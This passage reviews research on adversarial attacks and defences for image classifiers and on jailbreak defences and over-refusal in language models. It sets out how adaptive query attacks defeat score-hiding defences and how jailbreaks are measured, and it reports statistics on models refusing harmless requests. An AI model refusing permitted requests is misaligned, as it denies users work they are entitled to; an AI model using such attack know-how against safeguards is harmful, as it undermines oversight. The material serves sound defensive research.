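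Zimmer and Karame didn't test a combined attacker, but their results put bounds on how well one could do. Out of 100 images, the tuned single network classifies 87 correctly. Transfer attacks break 36 of those and query attacks break 57. The number that survive both attacks ranges from 30, if the 57 include all 36, to none, if the two groups overlap as little as possible. The last column gives this range for each model.

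| Model | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack | Surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned single network | 87% | 51% | 30% | 0–30% |
| Tuned group of seven | 90% | 47% | 46% | 3–46% |
| Tuned group of five | 87% | 62% | 44% | 19–44% |
| Tuned group of three | 90% | 51% | 47% | 8–47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% | 51–68% |

The adversarially trained network would keep at least 51%, while no tuned model could keep more than 47%. That difference is small for a test on 1,000 images, but the true gap is probably larger, because 51% is the figure for the least favourable overlap between the two attacks and 47% is the figure for the most favourable. These ranges apply to an attacker who runs the two attacks separately and keeps whichever image works. An attacker who starts the query search from a transferred image might break images that survive both separate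 attacks.

The individual scores may also be too high. Zimmer and Karame allowed only 500 queries per image, less than a quarter of the average that Square needed in Suya and colleagues' test. Allowing more queries can only lower accuracy under query attack, and might lower it more for some networks than for others, which could change the pattern seen in the learning-rate experiments.

Transfer attacks also need to run long enough. Suya and colleagues ran several against a DenseNet-201, aiming for one particular wrong answer. Running one attack longer raised its success from under 20% to nearly 80%. The image fools the surrogate almost immediately, long before success against the target peaks, so an attacker can't use that as the signal to stop. Longer runs don't always help, though. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate's loss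 kept rising.

No test can include every surrogate an attacker might build. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing some surrogates that process images much as the target does and some that process them very differently. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares two networks' internal responses to the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. For image networks, they suggest at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and one that scores below about 0.35. They give no experiments showing that this catches the most dangerous surrogates, but it would be a broader test than ten networks that all have default training settings.

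### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The experiments so far change several things at once. A low learning rate changes curvature, clean accuracy and gradient similarity. Adversarial training changes all three and also removes adversarial examples. Isolating smoothness would require networks with the same architecture, data and clean accuracy, and similar gradient lengths, but different curvature with respect to the pixels.

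The researcher should vary curvature by more than one method, such as changing the learning rate and adding Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' curvature penalty. If two networks have the same curvature but resist transfer attacks very differently, something else about their training must be responsible. The researcher would also have to train each network several times, because Zimmer and Karame's query-attack results differed by up to ten points under nominally identical settings.

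The experiment would then test each network against transfer attacks from three sets of surrogates: ordinary, adversarially trained, and trained with exactly the target's settings. Query attacks should continue until extra queries stop helping, and a combined attacker should try both transfer and query attacks on the same images.

If Zimmer and Karame are right, transfer attacks will succeed more often against smoother networks and query attacks will succeed less often, whichever method made the networks smooth. This should also hold when the surrogates share the target's training settings. If rougher networks no longer resist transfer attacks better when the surrogates are matched this way, their protection came from being trained differently from the attacker's models.

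Yang and colleagues' theory predicts instead that, among networks whose gradients are equally similar to the surrogate's, transfer attacks will succeed on fewer images when the network is smoother. If query attacks also succeed on fewer images, a developer can improve both defences by making a network smoother. Alternatively, smoothness might help against dissimilar surrogates but hurt against similar ones. The best degree of smoothness would then depend on which surrogates the attacker can get.

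## Defences that hide information from query attackers

A query attack can fail because an image has no adversarial example, or because the attacker doesn't find the one it has. Adversarial training is meant to remove adversarial examples by moving the decision boundary away from the data, which usually lowers clean accuracy. Several research groups try only to keep attackers from finding these examples. They leave the boundary where it is and change the scores that an attacker sees, which is gradient masking applied to attackers who can only send queries. Nearly every image keeps its label, so clean accuracy barely falls.

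A score-based attacker usually tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. These defences make it hard for the attacker to tell whether a change to the input has lowered the margin.

### Adding noise to every query

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each image before the network classifies it. Suppose a change to the image lowers the margin by 0.02, but the noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who compares one reading from before the change with one from after it will wrongly conclude 39% of the time that the margin rose. Averaging ten readings of each image cuts this error rate to 19%, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.2% but takes 100 times as many queries.

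The attacker can also test larger changes, which stand out more from the noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) claims that a little noise neutralizes most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues think such work overestimates how well small noise protects a model. When the noise and the attacker's test changes both had a size of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, one gradient-estimating attack on CIFAR-10 almost always succeeded.

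More noise protects better, but it can change the predicted label. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale) lowered a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%.

Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and limited perturbations to about 13/255. On CIFAR-10, 30% of ordinary Square attacks failed against the noise. When the attacker averaged ten readings within the same total budget, only 12% failed. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, but against Square it removed more than half of the protection. On ImageNet, averaging made two other attacks less successful because it left them fewer steps.

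### Reversing the scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, leave the image alone and alter the network's scores afterwards. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverse the order within each one:

$$m_{\text{shown}} = \big(2\lfloor m/\tau\rfloor + 1\big)\,\tau - m .$$

The service shows a true margin of 5 as 1. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 4, the service shows 2, so the attacker discards a useful change.

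They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench. The last two columns give accuracy under Square.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| Reversed scores | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

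An attacker who guesses how the defence works can keep the changes that raise the displayed margin. After 100 queries, this adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 81.4% under the ordinary Square attack. A second version of the defence, which replaces the sudden jumps between intervals with a sine wave, kept 78.3% accuracy against ordinary Square and 76.4% against the adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues stopped all their adaptive attacks at 100 queries.

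The defence also adjusts the scores to make the network's stated confidence more accurate, and the average error in confidence fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. But near the decision boundary, accurate confidence conflicts with hiding the true margin from attackers. If the true margin is 0.1, the network is at most 52% confident. Showing a margin of 5.9 instead implies at least 97% confidence in a ten-class network, which misleads the user as well as the attacker. The average error can still fall if few ordinary images lie that close to the boundary.

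### A dashed line

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) broke both versions with a simple tactic. The attacker looks for lower margins until 23 attempts in a row fail, then looks for higher ones, and keeps switching between the two. (This Fu is not the Fu of the label-smoothing experiment.)

Their own defence is meant to trap the attacker in both directions. With their settings, it shows a true margin m between 0 and 6 as either

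$$1.8 + 0.7m \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.8 - 0.3m,$$

alternating between the two formulas over 50 narrow bands. A true margin of 4.0 appears as 0.6, while 3.9 appears as 4.53. An attacker who reaches the 0.6 is stuck, because every smaller true margin above zero looks worse. An attacker looking for higher margins gets stuck on the other formula.

Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly, with a perturbation limit of about 13/255 and a limit of 2,500 queries. They used ordinary Square, the switching tactic, a variant that accepts half of the changes that look worse, and simulated annealing, which accepts such changes less often as the attack proceeds. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

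| Attack | No defence | Random noise | Reversed scores | Sine version | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary Square | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accepting half | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Fu and colleagues stress that the dashed line has the best worst case, at 60.9%. But that number comes from the annealing attack, which leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%. Annealing is a weak attack, so surviving it is little evidence that a defence would resist a strong adaptive attacker. The random-noise column also omits averaging, the obvious attack on that defence.

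A stronger attack on the dashed line seems possible. The first formula always gives at least 1.8 and the second at most 1.8, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula produced a displayed margin and reverse the calculation. A displayed margin of 0.6 must come from a true margin of (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.0, and 4.53 from (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. The same method works in every higher interval. If the service returns precise scores, ordinary Square should then do as well as it does against no defence. None of the tested tactics reverses the calculation in this way. The attacker would have to learn or guess the settings, but the published defaults are a natural first guess.

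Fu and colleagues prove that an attacker who follows the ordinary rule has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of success against a randomized version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. This bound holds if the true margin starts at 6 or more and no step changes it by as much as 0.5. The Square attack still succeeded on about 30% of images protected by that version, so these conditions must often not hold.

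### Turning the gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses the network's gradients to choose which probabilities to return. It keeps the top label and looks for probabilities that would lead an attacker to infer a slope pointing away from the true one. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated answers doesn't help. Reversing the calculation would also be harder than with the dashed line, because a query attacker doesn't have the network's gradients.

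The tests allowed 1,000 queries and perturbations of up to about 13/255. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the Square attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The successful attacks took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. This suggests that some early changes worked by luck and that the search then stalled.

The explanation is less certain. Javeri and colleagues prove that if the true and displayed gradients differ by an angle θ, a very small random change gives the attacker the wrong verdict with probability at least θ/180°. In attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged about 25° to 28°, which implies errors on roughly 15% of such changes. An attacker who followed the displayed gradient would still make about 90% of the ideal progress at each step. This distortion seems too mild to explain the whole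 effect, and Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements don't establish causality.

Javeri and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on ImageNet with a vision transformer, another type of image network. An attack that reverses direction when it stalls succeeded on 30.1% of images, and one that uses averaging succeeded on 24.0%. The ordinary Square attack had already succeeded on 33.8% with a limit on each pixel value. The paper doesn't state which kind of limit the adaptive tests used. If it was the same one, neither adaptive attack beat ordinary Square, and the defence has not yet been tested against an attack designed specifically for it.

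The defence preserves clean accuracy, but it also changes the returned probabilities, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. On ImageNet, the changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes. That exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. The average for the defence by Chen and colleagues was 0.28. These changes don't affect users who need only the label, but users who rely on the probabilities to decide which doubtful cases a human should review may send the wrong ones.

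### Attackers who ignore the scores

These defences don't affect a transfer attack if they leave the labels unchanged. If the network labelled an image "dog" before the defence was added, it still does afterwards. Zimmer and Karame's default CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under transfer attack, and reversing its scores would not change that. Chen and colleagues state that their defence doesn't apply to transfer attacks. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues report transfer tests, and Qin and colleagues leave transfer attacks to future work.

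A label-only attacker also sees the same answers as before. Chen and colleagues exclude this attacker too, Fu and colleagues write that their defence neither helps nor harms in that setting, and Javeri and colleagues don't test against such an attacker. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use only the labels, so altering the scores can at most make that attacker as slow as a label-only one.

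Chen and colleagues' figures show when an attacker would do better by ignoring the scores. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network for 2,500 queries. The defence barely changes any labels, so the results should be nearly the same on a defended network. The limits here apply to the total distance an image moves, which is at most 1.74 under the usual 8/255 limit.

| Distance limit | RamBo, labels only | Square against reversed scores |
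|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 63.5% |

At the smallest of these limits, RamBo achieves almost nothing, and an attacker does better with the misleading scores than with no scores. At the largest limit, the attacker does far better without them.

Random noise works differently because it can change labels. The model may label the same image near the boundary "cat" on one query and "dog" on the next, which disrupts a label-only attacker trying to follow the boundary. Noise may also restore the correct label of a transferred image that only just crossed the boundary, but an image well past it stays misclassified.

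An attacker can also use the network's answers to train surrogate models. QueryNet, a query attack that does this, reduced the accuracy of the network with reversed scores to 49.6% after 2,500 queries, while Square reduced it to 80.6%.

### Irregular scores and smooth networks

Reversing the scores raised accuracy under Square from 0.09% to 80.59% without changing the network's weights. The network's own loss was as curved as before, and its images had almost exactly the same adversarial examples. High accuracy under a query attack is therefore not evidence that a network is smooth or that its worst-case accuracy is high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would raise AutoAttack scores in an "undesirable manner".

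The defence also adds jumps to the displayed loss, making it less smooth. Zimmer and Karame suggested that query attacks converge more easily on less smooth models, but here the jumps stop them. This doesn't refute their experiments, in which networks trained at very low learning rates did worse under query attack. A network's natural roughness may still lead the attacker in useful directions, whereas these defences add irregularities designed to mislead. Smoothness could still help by removing adversarial examples, which none of the score-altering defences does.

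Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it returns a majority vote. Qin and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker estimate gradients more accurately. The smoothing that makes a guarantee possible therefore also gives the attacker clearer information about images the guarantee doesn't cover.

Chen and colleagues also ran a query attack on their version of the *TRS* ensemble, a test missing from that paper's main experiments. The ensemble had 88.6% clean accuracy and 23.9% after 2,500 Square queries at 8/255. Under the same attack, the ordinary network, which has a different architecture, kept 0.09%, and the defence that reverses scores kept 80.6%. An evaluation that used only Square would therefore rank the score-reversing defence, which removes no adversarial examples, far above an ensemble trained to be robust.

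### The value of slowing an attacker down

Defenders reply that real attackers face limits that a worst-case analysis ignores. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only outputs doesn't know which defence is running and must use queries to find out. They add that score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries while label-only attacks need thousands, and that good surrogates require training data the attacker may not have. If a service charges for queries or blocks accounts that send many similar images, a defence that multiplies the number of queries needed by 50 can stop an attack that is still possible in principle.

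This argument is strongest when an attacker needs a fresh adversarial example for every target and has few queries for each. It is weaker for a malware author, who may need only one file to get through and can spend weeks finding it. It also assumes that the defence stays secret or is hard to undo, which is doubtful for the one shown by the dashed line.

A developer can also combine reversed scores with adversarial training. Adding reversed scores to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Square attack from 67.4% to 80.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at 87.0%. Adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, but it also makes the network more robust to attacks that ignore the scores.

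## Refusing harmless requests as the price of language-model safety

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers write prompts called jailbreaks to get around that training. A more cautious model may resist more jailbreaks, but it may also refuse a gardener who asks how to kill weeds. This over-refusal is the closest equivalent to losing accuracy on clean inputs, because in both cases a defence against attackers makes the model worse for everyone else.

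### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Clean and robust accuracy are measured on the same images, so robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. For a language model, over-refusal is measured on harmless requests and attack success on harmful ones, so neither rate limits the other.

Text also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, which is supposed to keep changes to an image small enough not to change its correct label. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs harmless requests with harmful ones that differ by as little as possible, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Changing a word or two reverses the right response, so Yang and colleagues' argument that image classes lie far apart doesn't carry over to the wording of requests.

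What counts as harmful is also a matter of judgement. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used three language models to decide which test prompts were harmless. They rejected Claude 3 Opus as a fourth judge because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. With a stricter panel, some of the refusals they count as mistakes would have counted as correct. Experts who knew the guidelines well labelled only 94% of a sample correctly.

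Helpfulness is also hard to measure, because one measure can improve while another worsens. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Over-refusal rose from 2.4% to 4.8%, but the average quality score of the answers to harmless questions also rose, from 76% to 82%.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that inserts punctuation marks into every prompt. A judge model scored the answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 10, and the average across 33 models fell from 8.62 to 8.35. The paper doesn't count refusals, so the drop could mean that about 3% of good answers became refusals or that nearly every answer got slightly worse, which would be very different experiences for users.

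### Two tests of over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, 25 for each of ten types. The types include figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games, definitions of crimes, historical events and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are harmful counterparts, which expose models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time is unsafe and then suggest ways to do it.

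The table gives their results for 2023 models, counting full and partial refusals together. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36.0% |
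| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B made it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. But GPT-4 refused fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones than Mistral 7B did with the prompt, so the trade-off within one model doesn't show what a different model could achieve. Llama 2's original system prompt doubled its over-refusal but didn't increase the number of harmful requests it refused on this test, because it already refused all of them at least partially.

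Röttger and colleagues think that models over-refuse because they react to individual words such as "kill" rather than to the whole sentence. For example, when a user asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 responded that the request was illegal. If they are right, training on more harmless examples that contain alarming words could correct much of the over-refusal.

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the grading method. Llama 2 with its original prompt refused 59.6% of harmless prompts when graded by human annotators, 48.4% when graded by a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and 36.0% when graded by GPT-4. Any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, even if it is inaccurate, so a model could answer all 250 prompts wrongly and still have an over-refusal rate of zero.

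OR-Bench is much larger. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one into five borderline versions. They kept about 80,000 versions that at least two of the three judges considered harmless. They also compiled a subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts.

Researchers ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused, and again by how many hard harmless prompts they refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Safer models therefore tended to over-refuse more, although newer models typically over-refused less than their predecessors.

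Some of that correlation may come from how Cui and colleagues built the test. The judges passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one prompt in ten was harmful before this filter, 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000 accepted prompts, more than the whole hard subset. A prompt enters that subset because good models refuse it, and they are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt. Some of the recorded over-refusals may therefore be correct refusals, and safe models would make more of them.

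### Is some over-refusal unavoidable?

The argument that some loss is unavoidable starts from the fact that a harmless request and a harmful one can be word for word the same. Cui and colleagues take a borderline example from OpenAI in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter can send the same text. If the model receives nothing else, it must treat both senders alike, however it is trained. The loan applications with identical details and different outcomes posed the same problem for classifiers.

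How many innocent people a developer should turn away depends on what is at stake. Suppose that a share q of the people who send a given text mean harm. Helping one of them does damage H, and refusing an innocent person loses a benefit B. Refusing does less damage than answering if

$$qH > (1-q)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

For a question about shoplifting, the harm from answering a thief (H) may be about as large as the benefit of answering a harmless sender (B), so the model should answer unless more than half the senders are thieves. For a question that could help someone make a weapon, H might be 1,000 times B. Refusing is then better once about one sender in 1,000 intends harm, even though the other 999 lose a useful answer. Röttger and colleagues also accept some over-refusal in many applications if it makes a model significantly safer.

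The opposing view is that today's models are far from this limit. Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless requests and at 2 for harmful ones. Refusing everything above 1.65 blocks 5% of harmless requests and 64% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises these shares to 16% and 84%. With this filter, the developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. But if a better filter moves the centres 4 apart, a threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones. Better filters can therefore reduce both errors until the only mistakes left involve harmful and harmless requests with identical wording and context.

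Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report such an improvement. Their defence measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text while it writes an answer, and compares this with the spread at the end of the prompt. If attention stays unusually wide, the defence weakens or reverses the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state. The next table gives results for five models, averaged over seven types of jailbreak and two over-refusal tests, one of them XSTest.

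| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |

With the defence, eight of the 12 models that Dang and colleagues tested resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests. The other four also resisted more jailbreaks, but they refused more harmless requests. Dang and colleagues left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

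When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B still resisted 93.7% of jailbreaks but refused 77.8% of harmless requests. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would have seen little difference between the versions with and without the comparison.

### The cost of steering a model

An older family of defences, called steering or representation engineering, pushes the model in a fixed direction, which Dang and colleagues avoid. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state at several layers while it answers. Researchers find the vector by comparing the model's internal states on examples of good and bad behaviour. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on what steering gains and loses.

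The analysis rests on three assumptions. First, steering moves the model's final internal state a distance λr, where r is the steering strength and λ is a constant. Second, this movement favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by a margin of at least Δ. Third, for questions unrelated to the behaviour, the movement pushes the likely answers up or down at random, with standard deviation σ. In tests on two versions of Llama 2, the first and third assumptions held approximately for small r, and the average aligned and misaligned answers moved apart as the second requires.

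A language model's probability for each answer depends exponentially on a score, so a fixed advantage in the score multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \;\ge\; e^{\Delta\lambda r}\times\frac{P_0(\text{aligned})}{P_0(\text{misaligned})},$$

where P₀ stands for probabilities without steering. (Wolf and colleagues write this with a hyperbolic tangent. Their printed theorem omits a factor of ½ that appears in the proof, and the version here follows the proof.)

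Helpfulness in their second theorem means the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. If p₀ is that probability without steering,

$$P(\text{correct}) \;\le\; \frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1+\tfrac12(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2r^2\right)}.$$

The bound includes only the T most likely next words or word fragments, and ε is the total probability of all the others. The numbers α and β depend on the question, and α is at most 1. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for T = 10.

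The loss grows with r² because random changes to the scores largely cancel when they are small. If two wrong answers each have a weight of 1, and steering raises one's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, their total weight rises only from 2 to 2.01. With changes of 1, it rises to 3.09, and the correct answer loses probability.

Suppose an unsteered model gives aligned answers 25% of the time and answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly. Let Δλ be 1 and λσβ be 0.5, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated. Setting α = 1 and ε = 0, which makes the second bound as tight as possible, gives the following results.

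| Steering strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 78% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 98% | 49% |

Steering is therefore worthwhile in this model only when it is weak. Consistent with this, in experiments on Llama 2, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to switch the model from mostly bad to mostly good behaviour, or the reverse, with a moderate loss on multiple-choice exam questions.

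This theory doesn't predict over-refusal, because it covers wrong answers to unrelated questions. A question about killing a Python process is related to a vector made from harmful instructions. If the vector doesn't distinguish that question from a harmful request, the push towards refusal isn't random, and steering multiplies the odds of refusing by the same factor as for a harmful request. With r = 2.5, that factor is about 12, and a model that refused 5% of such harmless questions would refuse 39% after steering. Performance could therefore fall much more steeply on XSTest than on exam questions.

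The theory also does not apply to every defence. Wolf and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better because it makes many small changes for several behaviours at once, and these changes do not necessarily act as random noise on everything else.

### Sixteen defences on the same prompts

Mia and colleagues ran 16 defences on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. A judge model classified responses as refusals or not, and partial refusals counted as over-refusal. XSTest's harmful prompts are plain requests, so Mia and colleagues also ran nine types of jailbreak on 50 harmful instructions from another dataset, for a total of 450 attempts per defence.

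The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Answer quality is an average of scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness on the harmless prompts.

| Defence | Harmless prompts refused | Plain harmful prompts answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 2.5% | 34.0% | 76.0% |
| Self-Eval | 5.2% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 77.5% |
| SafeProbing | 6.4% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 74.6% |
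| ICD | 7.2% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 76.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 22.0% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase | 33.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| JBShield | 87.6% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 32.2% |
| Robust Aligned | 100% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Robust Aligned and Prompt Guard have a perfect score on plain harmful prompts because they refused all 450 prompts in XSTest. Only 200 of those prompts are harmful, so their overall accuracy is 44.44%, lower than the 55.56% they would have scored by answering everything. These results may reflect a badly chosen threshold or a fault in the set-up more than the methods themselves.

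Robust Aligned refused every harmless question in the test, but it still answered disguised harmful requests in 30 of the 450 jailbreak attempts.

SafeProbing, which checks for signs of harmful content while the model writes, let through 23 jailbreaks and refused 16 harmless prompts, compared with 153 and 20 for the undefended model. The difference of four refusals is too small to show that SafeProbing reduces over-refusal, but it clearly blocked many more jailbreaks without a large increase in over-refusal.

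On this test, SafeProbing greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, to 5.1%, with almost no extra refusals, but a developer who wanted a lower rate would have to accept more over-refusal. Paraphrase, which rewords each request before the model sees it, cut successful jailbreaks to 0.7%, but the model refused a third of harmless prompts and its answer quality fell from 76% to 47%.

These results don't carry over reliably to other models. SafeProbing raised over-refusal on Qwen3.5-4B from 2.4% to 7.6% and roughly doubled the response time. Self-Reminder raised over-refusal by 14 percentage points on Llama but only 2.4 on Qwen.

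Mia and colleagues also rank the defences by a combined score for security, answer quality and speed, and the undefended Llama model comes second of 17. They conclude that adding a defence doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. But the security score uses only XSTest's plain harmful requests. The undefended model answered 2.5% of those and 34% of the jailbreaks, so a ranking that included the jailbreaks would favour the better defences much more.

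### A million requests

Nearly half of the prompts in XSTest are harmful, but most people who use a chatbot want nothing harmful. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. At an over-refusal rate of 8%, the system would refuse 79,920 harmless requests, and at 0.4% it would refuse 3,996. The next table assumes that the system also refuses 950 of the harmful requests.

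| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 79,920 | 1.2% |
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 19% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% |

At a false-alarm rate of 8%, the system refuses 84 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests instead of 950 would barely change that ratio, so most of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

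Overall accuracy is a poor measure here too. A model that answered everything would be right on 99.9% of these requests, and one that refused everything would be right on only 0.1%, even though both would score close to 50% on XSTest.

The undefended Llama model refused 8% of XSTest, but it might refuse far less than 1% of everyday questions. Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts to look alarming, and few real requests do. XSTest is useful for finding particular faults, but a developer needs a sample of real traffic to find out how many users a defence affects.

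### What developers report

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it used 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations to test a version that guards against dangerous chemistry questions. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

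A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported a system that refused 0.05% of real traffic and required 3.5% more computation. Testers who tried to break it found about one serious vulnerability per 198,000 queries. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The newer system works in two stages, and only exchanges that look suspicious in the first reach the second, which takes more compute. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second confirms 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests and runs the second stage on one in 20. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently catches 97% of harmful requests, the system catches 94%.

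Anthropic's two refusal figures are strong evidence that a defence can protect against some jailbreaks while affecting very few users. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those may be correct. But these classifiers cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects that most conversations never touch, so the average over all traffic can be low even if a small group of users is refused often. If chemists sent 5,000 of the million requests and received all 500 refusals, their refusal rate would be 10%. The figures also exclude refusals by the Claude model itself, which the classifiers don't control, so they can't be compared directly with over-refusal rates on XSTest.

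For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a form of training that rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that is still safe. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. With the newer method, a model can respond to the shoplifting question without working out who is asking, by giving advice on store layout and staff training that helps a shopkeeper much more than a thief.

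Safe completions weaken the argument that over-refusal is unavoidable when honest and malicious users send identical requests, because that argument assumes a model can only comply or refuse. A conflict remains when an honest user needs the dangerous details, as a toxicologist might. That user now gets a general answer instead of a refusal, which a benchmark that counts refusals would record as an improvement. Measuring the remaining loss requires grading how useful the answers are.

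## What a trade-off looks like when the attacker adapts

A developer can estimate how often a defence refuses harmless requests by testing it on a sample of them. Ordinary users don't study the defence, so the sample gives a fair estimate of the refusal rate for similar requests, and a larger sample makes it more precise. Attackers, however, can study the defence and adjust their attacks to it. If a defence blocks 95 of 100 jailbreaks in a fixed test that wasn't adapted to it, 95% is an upper bound on its protection against attackers who do adapt, and the true figure could be far lower. Testing 10,000 more jailbreaks of the same kinds would give a more precise figure for those kinds, but it wouldn't bring that figure closer to the worst case.

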